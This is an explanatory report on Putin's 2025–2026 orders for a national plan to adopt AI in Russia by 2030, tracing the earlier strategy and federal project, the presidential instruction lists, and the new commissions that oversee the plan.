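# Putin's order for a national plan to adopt AI in Russia

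## Russian AI policy before the order

On 10 April 2026 Russian President Vladimir Putin instructed the government and the regions to draft a national plan for adopting artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030. The plan is to cover the economy, public administration and what Russian officials call the social sphere (mainly health care, education and welfare). Russia has had a National AI Strategy since 2019, and the government ran a federal AI project from 2021 to 2024. Putin had set much the same goal in January 2023, when he gave officials a list of tasks that included bringing AI into every sector.

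### Models and their makers

Since 2023 Russian policy has turned towards generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. Most generative systems run on a large foundation model, a general-purpose model on which developers build many applications. *On the Main Trends for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Osadchuk, 2025) puts the lower limit for such a model at one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the July 2026 law on large models sets the same limit. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters so that others can run and adapt it. An AI agent plans and carries out a task of several steps, using other programs and data sources. An agent in a welfare office, for example, might read an application, look up the applicant in a register and draft the reply.

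Two companies dominate Russian work on generative AI. Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank, opened its chatbot GigaChat for testing in April 2023 and also makes the image generator Kandinsky. Yandex, which runs the country's best-known search engine, has offered the voice assistant Alice since 2017 and released its language model YandexGPT in May 2023. In October 2025 it released a successor family of models called Alice AI. A group of Russian investors bought most of Yandex's Russian business from its foreign-registered parent company in 2024. The bank T-Bank, the telephone operator MTS and the social media company VK also develop models.

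Sberbank is also close to policymaking. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (Gokhberg, Turovets and Vishnevsky, 2025) recounts that in the summer of 2019, a few months before the strategy appeared, the bank signed an agreement with the government on developing AI. Sberbank hosts AI Journey, the yearly conference where Putin usually announces AI policy. At the 2019 conference, large Russian companies founded the AI Alliance, their lobby and coordinating body.

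Russia is one of the few countries with large models of its own, as Gokhberg and colleagues point out, but it is well behind the United States and China. Digital Watch's *Russia aims for AI leadership by 2030* describes it as trailing both, in a report on a speech by Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, who argued that local talent and domestic models could improve its place by 2030. The consultancy Kesarev's *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025) found that the state's AI targets up to 2030 follow a "catch-up development" model, and that Russia does not present itself as a front-runner. These are judgements by people close to the industry, not measurements. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2023) compared the 5.2 billion roubles (about $57 million) that the Kremlin had allocated to AI research for 2024 with US federal spending in 2022, which was fifty times as large. American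 venture capital firms had invested seven times more than the US government.

### The 2019 strategy

Putin approved the National AI Strategy on 10 October 2019 by Decree 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*. Its stated aims are a better quality of life, national security and a competitive economy, including a leading position in AI worldwide. The strategy covers research, software, data, hardware, skilled people and regulation. One of its mandatory principles is technological sovereignty, meaning that Russia should rely mainly on domestic AI.

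Some of the goals were very ambitious. Russian companies were to have microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world by 2024, and the shortage of AI specialists was to end by 2030. The text is vaguer about adoption. Its measure of demand is "an increase in the number of organizations" that use AI, including public authorities, with no target figure or baseline.

Decree 490 also required the government to create a federal project on AI, fund the strategy in every federal budget from 2020 to 2030, and report to the president annually on progress. The strategy made an existing government commission on digital development the coordinator.

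Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2019) criticised the strategy's lack of concrete deadlines, a budget and any means of enforcement, and noted that there was no information on who led the commission or to whom it reported. The criticism holds for the strategy as published. Putin had left the numbers to a separate action plan, in which the government was to set target values for 2024 and 2030, so much depended on what the ministries put in that plan.

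### The federal project "Artificial Intelligence"

In Russia, a federal project is a spending programme with its own officials, yearly targets and budget lines. The government approved the federal project for AI in August 2020, and it ran from January 2021 to the end of 2024 under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko and the economic development ministry. Its budget was 24.1 billion roubles of state money and 5.1 billion from other sources, according to the *National strategy* page of Russia's national AI portal.

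The Government Commission on Digital Development's planning document, *Passport of the Federal Project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), begins with the goal that businesses and citizens use AI products based mainly on Russian technology, but most of its targets concern supply. The state was to give grants to 569 small companies by 2024, fund six research centres a year and pay for about fifty trials of AI in priority industries. Universities and training courses were to turn out 4,241 AI specialists in 2024, up from 650 in 2019.

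The project exceeded several of its targets. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education's *In 2024 Publications on Artificial Intelligence Exceeded Target Values* reports 165 articles in top-quartile journals, against a planned 90. It also reports an h-index in AI of 78 for Russia, against a planned 56, which means that 78 Russian papers on AI had at least 78 citations each. Saprykina's *Policy and Governance of AI in Higher Education and Science* reports that universities had 122 AI degree programmes by June 2024. By then, 4,148 lecturers had been retrained. The passport's targets were about fifty programmes and 3,360 lecturers. A second round of selection brought the number of research centres to twelve.

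There is much less evidence on how widely AI was used. The passport has one main indicator related to use, the share of federal agencies that had amended their digital programmes to include AI and were carrying out the measures in them. The target was 100 percent from 2022 onwards. An agency could meet it with a revised programme and a single small trial, so the figure is a poor measure of how much AI its staff used. Among companies, Gokhberg and colleagues found that demand was patchy and concentrated in large firms. They said this was because prices were high, skilled people were scarce and organisations in several industries had not yet digitised their basic operations.

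### How a presidential instruction works

Putin directs this system largely through lists of instructions. He usually begins by asking for something in general terms in a speech or at a meeting. Some weeks later, the Kremlin publishes a list that turns the request into numbered tasks, each with a date and the name of the official responsible. Those officials then report back.

In his speech at the AI Journey conference in December 2024, Putin asked the government to help regions and municipalities provide services with generative AI (Kremlin transcript, *AI Journey international conference*, 2024). According to www1.ru's *The President of Russia instructed to support regions* (2025), a list of presidential instructions issued about three weeks later obliged the government to give the regions "methodological assistance" with safe AI. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had to report on it by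 15 May 2025.

A list binds the officials named in it but is not a law, so companies acquire new duties only if ministries write rules or parliament passes a statute. Some of the dates in a list are deadlines for finishing the work, while others only set when a report is due, often every six or twelve months, and leave open when the work must be done.

The closest forerunner of the 2026 order is list Pr-172, which Putin approved on 29 January 2023. It grew out of the AI Journey conference of November 2022. "The goal for the current decade is to ensure mass introduction of artificial intelligence," Putin said there, according to TASS's *Russia needs to mass implement AI in all areas this decade*, and he named the economy, the social sphere and public administration as the areas to cover. In April 2026 he ordered a plan for the same three areas.

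Pr-172, the President of Russia's *List of Instructions Following the Conference "Journey into the World of Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), has twelve sections and assigns most of its tasks to Mishustin. By 1 September 2023 the government had to rewrite its national projects and state programmes to provide for AI in every branch of the economy and social sphere. State-owned companies had to make AI a priority in their investment programmes by mid-March, and the health ministry had to open up large sets of anonymised patient data by July. Putin could not give orders to parliament or the AI Alliance in the same way, so the list "recommends" that the State Duma, the lower house, speed up a bill on anonymising personal data. This recommendation still sets a deadline and names the speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, as the person responsible.

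Putin returned to the subject at a government meeting on 19 July 2023. Two days later the government set up a headquarters to check that officials were carrying out instructions on AI. The *Operational headquarters* page of Russia's national AI portal lists its achievements. The July meeting also led to a new list of instructions, which the Kremlin published in September and Interfax summarised in *Putin orders faster implementation of AI in state corporations, public entities* (2023). Readers can follow several of the January tasks through these two sources.

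| Task in the January 2023 list | Date set | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies that receive federal subsidies use modern technology, including AI | 15 April 2023 | Putin told the government to speed up and set a new date, 15 October 2023 (Interfax) |
| Extend support for AI research centres to 2030 | 1 March 2023 | Putin ordered it again, with a report due by 1 December 2023 (Interfax) |
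| Add AI to university and retraining courses | 1 June 2023 | Putin ordered a compulsory module, in stages from 2024 (Interfax) |
| Rank universities by the quality of their AI training | 15 July 2023 | Done (Russia's national AI portal) |
| Measure AI use in an "intellectual maturity index" | Report by 15 October 2023 | Calculated for the first time (Russia's national AI portal) |
| Create yearly prizes for AI work | 15 October 2023 | Done (Russia's national AI portal); Putin named the winning regions in December 2024 |

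The government says it finished the tasks that called for a ranking, an index or a prize. The subsidy rule, unlike those tasks, would have forced companies to change how they work, and the government was still drafting it five months after the deadline. Six tasks are a small sample, and a repeated order can also mean that Putin wanted more than the first one required, as seems likely with the university courses. Still, Putin has moved such deadlines before, so those in the 2026 documents may move too.

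### The 2024 revision

Pr-172 also called for a new version of the strategy, with measures for the "widespread" adoption of AI. Mishustin and Anton Vaino, the president's chief of staff, had until 1 June 2023 to prepare the draft decree. In late November Putin promised to sign it "shortly", according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He signed it as Decree 124 on 15 February 2024, eight and a half months after the draft was due.

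The amendments run to about forty pages. The new text attributes part of Russia's difficulties to foreign restrictions and acknowledges shortages of computing power, skilled people and mature domestic products, TASS reported. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024), a summary for the audit firm BABL AI, says the strategy also acknowledges dependence on imported hardware and low adoption in government. Russia had not met its 2019 promise to produce world-class processors by 2024.

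Decree 124 added large generative models to the strategy, which had not been foreseen in the 2019 version. A month earlier, Putin had told the government to arrange for their development and use in key industries, according to TASS's *Putin instructs to develop big generative AI models for economy*. Federal agencies must now follow the strategy in their planning, and Putin recommended that regional and local governments do so too.

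The revision also replaces mostly qualitative goals with numerical targets. Universities are to produce 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,000 in 2022. The share of citizens who trust AI is to rise from 55 to 80 percent, and yearly sales of AI development and operation services from 12 billion to at least 60 billion roubles. Officials expected the economy to gain up to 11.2 trillion roubles in total, a figure repeated in the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024).

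Such figures depend heavily on what counts as AI. Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI* (2023) reported that Mishustin had put the Russian AI market in 2022 at almost 650 billion roubles. That is more than fifty times the strategy's starting figure of 12 billion for the same year, so the two figures must measure different things.

When the federal project ended in 2024, AI policy moved into a new national project, "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State", which runs to 2030 and has its own federal project on AI. In 2024, almost five years after Putin signed Decree 490, the government was still working out how much AI the country used. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko announced a survey of organisations and public authorities to measure adoption. The survey was to begin on 19 August and, HSE University reported, would supply the data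 for the strategy's indicators.

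## What Putin ordered, from November 2025 to April 2026

Putin asked for the adoption plan three times within five months. He first asked in his speech at AI Journey on 19 November 2025, then in writing in list of instructions Pr-22 on 3 January 2026, and again at a Kremlin meeting on 10 April. The April order could look new in press reports such as *Putin orders major AI project* (2026), by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which mentions neither of the earlier requests. Most of what Putin added in April concerned related matters: education, risk assessment, defence, sales abroad and how to pay for AI.

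### The November speech

On the day of the speech, Putin first spent an hour and a half in an AI briefing at Sberbank's headquarters, according to Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world* (2025). The briefing compared AI development around the world and covered its use in public administration. He then toured an exhibition of Russian products with Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, and the minister of digital development, Maksut Shadayev.

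In his speech on generative AI, Putin asked the government and regional leaders for a national plan to introduce the technology across the country, by industry and by region, according to *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* in the trade journal NEI Magazine. He presented the plan as the way to reach the National AI Strategy's economic goal of more than 11 trillion roubles by 2030. By that year, all key industries should use products built on generative AI, and assistants and AI agents should be used in "most management and production processes". Under the 2019 strategy, the goal was only for more organisations to use AI.

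Putin said the plan would be the most important tool for creating demand for Russian foundation models and would "create an entire market" for generative systems. Ministries, hospitals and factories that adopt AI under the plan would become customers of Sberbank, Yandex and a few smaller developers, though an official who wanted only the best tool for a job might choose another supplier. The plan is therefore an industrial policy as well as a programme for modernising offices and factories.

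He reserved some of this market for Russian suppliers. According to TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions* (2025), he said Russia should "rely solely on our own technologies" in state governance, security and law enforcement. Reuters's *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) describes a narrower rule, under which only Russian models may be used for national security and intelligence gathering, so that data does not leave the country. The difference matters because public administration is one of the plan's three areas, and under TASS's version every ministry would have to use Russian technology.

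Putin also wanted a body with the authority to set tasks and check results. He argued that the existing analytical centre under the digital ministry lacked the administrative weight for this, according to the law firm KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). His request led to the presidential commission, created in February 2026. Alongside it, the government, ministries and agencies were to supply full information in March 2026 on how the economy, the social sphere and the regions used AI. The speed of adoption was also to become the most important indicator in the yearly ranking of the regions' digital transformation.

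### How the wording changed

Pr-22 came about six weeks after the speech. The Kremlin summarised Pr-22's item on the plan in a note of 15 May 2026, the day the presidential commission first met. The summary is broader than the November wording but more exact about where and when.

| Date | Occasion | What the plan should introduce | Where | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | AI Journey speech | Generative AI | The whole country, by industry and region | In use in all key industries by 2030 |
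| 3 January 2026 | List Pr-22 | AI technologies | The economy, the social sphere and public administration, at federal and regional level | 2027–2030 |
| 10 April 2026 | Kremlin meeting | AI | All key sectors, with allowance for differences between industries and regions | By 2030 |

The scope therefore changed from generative AI to AI in general in January, not in April. The January date is based on the Kremlin's paraphrase, written four months after the list. Officials did not all change their language at once. On 6 February Andrei Vorobyov, the governor of the Moscow Region and chair of a State Council commission on the data economy, still spoke of a national plan for "generative artificial intelligence" (Institute of the Information Society, 2026).

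The change could make the plan much easier to fulfil. AI in general includes tools such as face recognition and demand forecasting, which Russian organisations had used for years before chatbots appeared. Depending on how the government defines its indicators, an agency could count these tools as adoption. The plan would then do little for the market in language models that Putin had described in November.

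The period 2027–2030 also dates from January. In November Putin had named only the end year, 2030, and he repeated it in April. A 2027 start gave the government a year to write the plan and four years to carry it out.

Pr-22 covers more than the plan. Slides by Russia's economic development ministry cite one item on using the results of a foresight study, in which experts try to identify promising lines of research, and another on bilateral cooperation with other countries.

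### The April instructions

In mid-January Putin announced that he would soon discuss with the country's high-technology companies how to create and roll out Russian AI, according to TASS's *Russia needs sovereign AI technologies*. The Kremlin meeting of 10 April fits that description. Government officials and representatives of leading IT companies attended, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026).

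Putin wanted the plan to bring AI into all key sectors by 2030, including industry, logistics, education and public administration, while allowing for differences between regions and industries. He had asked for nearly all of this before. The technology news site www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) mentions a "strict schedule" up to 2030 but gives no interim dates. Regional officials took the order as applying to them too. Six days after the meeting, Ilya Nachvin, the digitalisation minister of Tatarstan, a republic on the Volga, cited it when he presented the republic's own AI programme, according to his ministry's *Ilya Nachvin discusses the launch of a large-scale AI development programme* (2026). That programme runs from 2026 to 2030, starting a year before the national plan.

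**Foundation models.** Putin said Russia should have foundation models that are "globally competitive" and as sovereign as possible, according to TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*. He explained that sovereignty means Russian companies should carry out the full cycle of development, so that Russian engineers control all of a model's parameters.

It is less clear how much foreign material such a model may contain. According to www1.ru, development and training should proceed "without regard to foreign algorithm libraries". But TASS's *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress* quotes Putin as saying that developers in various countries share whole libraries of algorithms, and that Russia should make effective use of this resource. The direct quotation is better evidence than the paraphrase. The difference matters in practice because companies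 save a great deal of work if they are allowed to build on foreign open code.

Putin told the government to develop a model for financing the industry with contributions from the state, private business and state corporations. He also wanted to draw on resources from the defence sector, and referred to the experience of leading AI countries. Business Magazine gives no sums or shares for the three contributors.

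**Regulation.** Putin wants rules to be flexible and encourage innovation. In November he had already called for the removal of "administrative and legal barriers" and warned against copying countries where regulation had slowed new products. Some of the barriers come from Russian officials. In its slides, the economic development ministry complains that research is slowed by proposals to certify every AI model and by a 70-day approval procedure for foreigners who take part in Russian AI research. Putin's aims can conflict here, because the security concerns that favour domestic models also favour checks on foreign scientists, such as the approval procedure.

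**Public reports.** Heads of ministries and agencies must report publicly on their use of AI and show specific systems. Business Magazine says they must do this "regularly", while www1.ru says once a year. This is the most promising of the April instructions as a check on officials, because they must at least have a working system to show. Under the federal project that ended in 2024, an agency could meet its target largely on paper. A demonstration is still weak evidence of adoption, because a ministry can demonstrate a system that hardly any of its staff use.

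**Education.** Putin called for education to adapt to AI, and some of this was already happening. Moscow State University announced a new AI faculty in April, with a first intake of 72 students in September, according to Ostrovsky's TIME article *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem* (2026). Sponsors pay for more than half of the places, and the faculty has access to one of the country's most powerful supercomputers. The intake is tiny compared with the strategy's target for AI graduates, most of whom will have to come from ordinary universities.

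**Risk.** The presidential commission is to assess the risks of AI. This too was an earlier task: the February decree that created the commission required it to analyse "key risks and threats" and coordinate measures against them, as Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) reports. Accounts of the April meeting do not list the risks Putin had in mind.

Nor do they set a deadline for the government to deliver the plan. The only dates in them are 2030 and the yearly demonstrations. A list of instructions could have set a deadline, but it is uncertain whether Putin issued one after this meeting. In its note of 15 May, five weeks later, the Kremlin still named Pr-22 as the instruction behind the plan and mentioned no list from April. Putin gave further orders on AI later in the year. The state news site Vesti reported one on 30 September that requires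 the government to collect scientific and technical information centrally for training Russian models. That order resulted from a meeting of the president's science and education council on 11 August. On 24 November, a year and five days after the AI Journey speech, Prime Minister Mishustin announced that a draft of the plan was ready.

### Putin's reasons

Sovereignty is the reason Putin has given most often. In November he called the possession of generative AI a matter of "state, technological, and, I would say, value sovereignty". On the last of these, he argued that language models have become one of the main tools for spreading information and can therefore influence "people's worldviews" and eventually the thinking of entire countries, according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. This concern extends beyond government use to any popular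 chatbot, including one that a pupil uses for homework. In April he went further and said that Russia's sovereignty and its very existence depend on keeping pace with global change.

His second reason is competition. The largest companies and the leading countries are competing to have their own foundation models, he said, according to TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*. Business Magazine's *Putin* (2025) reports that on 8 December he described the wide use of AI, robots and digital platforms as key to efficiency and complained that the new technology policy was moving too slowly. At a State Council meeting later that month, he took up a comparison of AI with the space programme and called AI "far, far more groundbreaking and all-encompassing", according to TASS. He called it a general-purpose technology, one that spreads into every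 area of life and automates a huge number of tasks. This argument for adopting AI everywhere fits the broader wording that Pr-22 introduced nine days later.

Policies that promote sovereignty can make Russian companies less competitive. A Russian factory competes best with the best AI it can get, so a preference for domestic models puts it at a disadvantage if the best is foreign. Putin argues that guaranteed demand will fund better Russian models. That may work in time, but until it does, the disadvantage falls on the organisations that adopt AI first.

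In April Putin also said that AI agents are "already approaching a new level of independence" and are learning to plan their actions, evaluate the results and interact with people and the real world, according to RT, which quotes the speech. He used this to show how fast the field was moving. It could also support more caution, since a system that plans and acts by itself can do more damage when it goes wrong, and risk assessment was on his list that day. At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, he again spoke of a new level of autonomy and called for adoption on a larger scale, the news site Moscow 24 reports.

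Putin gave a fourth reason in August 2026, when he said that robots and AI were especially important because several industries lacked workers, according to the news agency Prime. In May he had told an audience in Kazakhstan that AI might force millions of people to change their professions. The two statements are compatible if displaced workers can retrain for jobs in the industries that are short of staff.

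### Defence

Putin was interested in military AI before he ordered the plan. In April 2025 he told the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversees arms production, to make more use of domestic software and AI in automated systems for managing troops and weapons, according to TASS's *Putin calls for more active use of AI on battlefield*. In late December 2025 he discussed "additional measures" on AI for national security and defence with the permanent members of the Security Council, his senior advisory body on security, and raised the subject with the defence minister, Andrei Belousov. Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025) reports that he had also named AI as a priority at a separate meeting on the state armament programme, which drew on experience from the war in Ukraine. In January 2026 he said that autonomous systems in every environment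 needed Russian AI, above all national language models, and in April 2026 he asked for Russian AI for defence and security.

The Kremlin's summary of Pr-22 lists the economy, the social sphere and public administration, but not defence, so the adoption plan is not a military document. The April meeting covered both civilian and military uses of AI, and the presidential commission deals with both, so the armed forces probably have their own programme alongside the plan. The two are likely to use some of the same models. A Russian foundation model trained for ministries could also serve the army, and Putin justifies the cost of such models partly by defence.

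Military developers do not yet meet the standard of full sovereignty. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026) cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, that they use foreign open models such as Mistral, Qwen, LLaMA and YOLO in drones and guidance systems. These models are free to download, so sanctions do little to stop their use, and developers do not have to build their own from scratch.

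### Promotion abroad

Putin also told officials in April to promote Russian AI in foreign markets and to work more closely with partners in the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet republics), the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. He had hinted at one possible export in November, when he offered foreign partners data centres with their own nuclear power supply. The presidential commission discussed international cooperation and foreign sales at its first meeting, on 15 May. The Kremlin reported that the commission adopted "a number of practical decisions" but did not describe them.

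On 28 May, at the Eurasian Economic Forum in Astana, Kazakhstan, Putin announced an international AI alliance of scientific, academic and business communities from several countries. RT's *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026) reports that Russia helped set it up. He also proposed holding a high-level AI meeting in Russia in 2027 to discuss sovereign models, linked computing and energy infrastructure, and adapting AI to local needs. RT names no member countries or budget.

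The alliance may not be new. In November 2025 Gref thanked the members of an "International AI Alliance" for their willingness to cooperate, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper. It is unclear whether Putin meant the same organisation. Either way, the alliance is different from the Russian companies' own AI Alliance.

A country that worries about depending on American or Chinese models might like a third supplier, especially one that promises to adapt its systems to local needs. Russia also wants its partners to help it as well as buy from it. The economic development ministry's slides place the United States and China in the lead and Russia among the countries trying to catch up, with India, South Korea, Japan and members of the European Union. The ministry writes that Russia has no chips of its own, has difficulty importing them, and has very few AI scientists compared with its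 ten main competitors. It hopes that international cooperation will make up for some of this.

### How analysts explain the timing

Global Voices connects the April meeting with the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military reportedly chose many of its targets with Maven, a system that combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data. Strikes in the first days killed senior Iranian officials. A week after the war began, the Russian authorities shut down most mobile internet in Moscow for almost three weeks. Independent Russian media reported that Putin feared for his own safety. Global Voices takes his April statements on AI as further evidence that AI's use in Iran impressed him and the heads of the security services. It also sees a new emphasis on defence and sovereignty.

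The dates support only part of this. Before the first strike on Iran, Putin had already asked for the plan, issued Pr-22, discussed military AI with the Security Council and promised a meeting with technology companies. Sovereignty was already the main theme of the November speech. The war cannot explain why he wanted an adoption plan, though it may have made the April meeting more urgent and given defence a larger place in it. Global Voices acknowledges that the timing of the shutdown may be a coincidence.

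Global Voices also observes, more convincingly, that while Putin was calling for AI in every sector, the authorities were cutting off mobile internet and blocking foreign services. Banking apps and state services stopped working when the communications regulator tried to block virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. Global Voices expects the same campaign to restrict access to GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share the code and open-weight models that Putin wanted Russian engineers to use.

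Ostrovsky attributes the push to the departure of many of Russia's best technical specialists since the invasion of Ukraine. He sees the new faculty, the changed school curricula and the presidential commission as attempts to train replacements and build on Russia's strength in mathematics. Part of the push also benefits people close to Putin. His younger daughter, Katerina Tikhonova, heads the AI institute at Moscow State University, and Katheryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Ostrovsky that Tikhonova probably owes the post to her family. Tikhonova said at a conference in early April that "talent is everything". Ostrovsky disagrees, arguing that training does little to fix Russia's greatest weakness, its lack of advanced chips. The economic development ministry's slides also list this shortage among the country's limits.

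## The bodies that run the plan

In November 2025, Putin called for a stronger AI headquarters and gave the task to the government and the Presidential Administration, his own staff, according to KKMP. He found the existing centre, probably the Centre for AI Development, too weak. www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025) reports that the government decided to create that centre in June 2025 to pick out successful AI systems, help others copy them and align the work of the state, business and the regions. By August it had held its first session, with companies and regional officials, and planned to collect feedback through Gosuslugi, the state's online services portal, according to www1.ru's *The Center for Artificial Intelligence Development under the Government of Russia* (2025). Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko supervised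 it. Its tasks were to advise and coordinate, so it had little power over a ministry that wanted to act independently.

Other bodies already had roles in AI, including a headquarters dating from July 2023. An earlier government notice, which CSET translated, made the economic development ministry the main AI policymaker and set up an AI subcommittee under its minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, and Sberbank's Gref. According to www1.ru's *Curator of AI Development Appointed in Russia* (2024), the ministry was also to supervise a new division of the Skolkovo Foundation, part of the state development corporation VEB.RF, that would coordinate AI science from early 2025.

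### The presidential commission

Putin created the presidential commission by decree on 26 February 2026 to make AI policy more effective in the three areas that the adoption plan covers. According to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*, it coordinates federal and regional authorities, the Bank of Russia and other organisations. It also develops measures for technological leadership in areas including foundation models, computing capacity, electronic components and the electricity supply for data centres, which do not all fall under one ministry.

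The commission is supposed to help "neutralize" threats from AI, in the wording that Meduza quotes. Since the head of the domestic security service is a member, "threats" could easily mean foreign influence or data leaks, as well as systems that make dangerous mistakes.

The commission's first leaders were Maxim Oreshkin, deputy chief of staff in the Presidential Administration, and Grigorenko, who was also head of the government's staff. Oreshkin answers to the president and Grigorenko answered to the prime minister, so ministries would find it hard to ignore an instruction both men supported.

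Meduza's list of members includes Alexander Bortnikov, director of the Federal Security Service (FSB), and the ministers of defence, finance, economic development and digital development. Alexey Dyumin, a presidential aide and Putin's former bodyguard, is also a member. Gref and Tigran Khudaverdyan come from business. Meduza describes Khudaverdyan as a former Yandex executive, but in July the Kremlin identified him as an adviser to the company's chief executive.

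### What the commission did in May and July

The commission first met on 15 May 2026, eleven weeks after the decree. Members reviewed progress on the adoption plan, but the only decisions listed in the Kremlin's notice concern cooperation and sales abroad. The next meeting was planned for June but took place on 15 July.

At its July meeting, the commission reviewed proposals on introducing AI, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). Those present included Tatyana Kim, chief executive of the online marketplace Wildberries, who is not on Meduza's list. Grigorenko said afterwards that indicators were ready for 19 key sectors and that more than 350 agencies and organisations were discussing them, according to the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The government went further in the headline of its own notice, announcing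 indicators for all sectors of the economy.

"Ready" seems to have meant drafted, since the discussion was still going on and Grigorenko did not say that the commission had approved anything. The public record of the two meetings therefore shows that the commission supervised the drafting, while the cabinet and its ministries wrote the plan.

### The levels below

| Body | Led by | Main work |
|---|---|---|
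| Presidential commission | Oreshkin and, since November 2026, Dmitry Chernyshenko | Strategy, coordination of all authorities, risks |
| Government subcommission | Chernyshenko, who replaced Grigorenko | Priorities for adoption, criteria for Russian models, state support |
| Working groups | Not announced | Detailed proposals, mostly on carrying out the July 2026 law |
| State Council commission on the data economy | Andrei Vorobyov, governor of the Moscow Region | Regional experience that others can copy |
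| Regional commissions | Heads of the regions | Local coordination, proposals to the federal level |

Prime Minister Mishustin approved the membership of the **government subcommission** on 6 March 2026. *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026), by the law firm KKMP, describes it as an internal government headquarters with mainly practical tasks. Eight ministers belong to it, including those for health, education, agriculture and energy, whose ministries will have to arrange much of the adoption. The finance, justice and defence ministries, the FSB and the Moscow city government send representatives. KKMP names no company among the members. The subcommission's tasks include plans for data centres and criteria for deciding which AI models count as Russian.

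Companies take part through the working groups. Grigorenko told Vesti in September that the government had created 18 groups after parliament passed the July law, one of them jointly with business. The joint group is probably the one on support measures that the business newspaper Vedomosti had reported on in June. It was to be part of the subcommission and based at Digital Economy, a non-profit where technology companies and officials meet. In September the government was still choosing the group's members. Grigorenko said he had asked the groups what the support was supposed to achieve, since support for its own sake looked "very doubtful, at the least".

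**The State Council commission.** The State Council is an advisory body that brings together the president and regional governors. Vorobyov said in February that the commission's task was to propose successful practices for others to copy, according to IIS. He also proposed a register of effective AI systems for each field, such as health care or transport, and wanted use of the listed systems to be compulsory. A single listing could bring a developer customers all over the country. Vorobyov also asked for a clear division between fields where open-source AI is acceptable and those that need sovereign AI. At the same meeting, Grigorenko called for a regular exchange of information between Moscow and the regions, according to Business Magazine's *Russian regions to increase exchange of AI implementation experience* (2026).

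The February decree required regional leaders to set up their own AI commissions by 1 June 2026. The commissions collect proposals and forward them to the federal level. A region that met the deadline exactly had about six weeks before Grigorenko announced that the indicators were ready. It could still comment on the drafts, but it had little time to influence them from the start. Vorobyov's seat on the subcommission gives the regions another way to influence the plan, though their circumstances differ, and he pointed out that many have to rent space in data centres.

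### A new man in charge

Grigorenko left the government in October 2026, while the ministries were finishing the draft. He had supervised the 2025 centre, co-chaired the presidential commission and led the subcommission, so his departure affected every federal body in charge of the plan. Vesti reported on 30 October that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko would take over digitalisation. According to the newspaper Kommersant, Putin made Chernyshenko co-chair of the commission on 26 November, two days after Mishustin announced that the draft was ready. The news site Life reported on 26 November that Chernyshenko would also head the subcommission.

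Chernyshenko led the federal AI project from 2021 to 2024. He will now have to answer for indicators that Grigorenko negotiated with the ministries. If the ministries miss them, he can argue that the indicators were badly chosen.

### How a target reaches a ministry

Suppose the plan requires a certain share of clinics to use AI when examining X-rays. Officials have not published a full procedure for such a target, but their descriptions of each body suggest the following process.

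1. Putin orders the plan, and the health ministry works out a draft target. Companies, regions and other agencies comment on it.
2. The subcommission compares the draft with those of other ministries and decides which uses of AI have priority. The health minister, Mikhail Murashko, is a member, so he can argue for a lower figure.
3. The presidential commission reviews the indicators for all sectors. If the health ministry and the finance ministry disagree about money, Oreshkin and his co-chair can press them to settle.
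4. The government puts the target into the plan, and the health ministry becomes responsible for it.
5. The ministry reports its progress, and other state bodies check the data.

The last step was already in use for the 2026 targets, which covered 20 federal agencies. Grigorenko explained it at a State Council commission meeting on 24 June, according to the Institute of the Information Society (IIS, 2026). Agencies enter data on each milestone in a federal information system. The government's Analytical Center and a second state centre verify the entries, and officials can follow the results in real time.

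This check is stricter than the one in the old federal project, but the government is still checking itself. The ministry helps write its target and supplies the data, and the Analytical Center belongs to the same government that wants to show success. IIS also mentions no penalty for an agency that misses a target.

### Breaking deadlock

Putin justifies the new structure by arguing that AI needs someone with authority over all the ministries. Events before 2026 support his argument, since responsibility was spread over several bodies and the government repeatedly missed his deadlines. Some problems also don't fall to any single agency. A data centre for a state service needs chips, electricity, money and security clearance, so the industry, energy and finance ministries and the FSB can each delay it. All four now have a seat on at least one of the two federal bodies, and Oreshkin can take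 disputes to the president's office.

Work moved quickly after the February decree. Officials had indicators for 19 sectors within five months and a draft plan within nine. It is unclear how much the commission contributed to this. Putin had ordered the plan in January, before the commission existed, and the ministries would have had to write it anyway. Neither the Kremlin's notice of the May meeting nor Grigorenko's account of the July one mentions a dispute that the commission settled.

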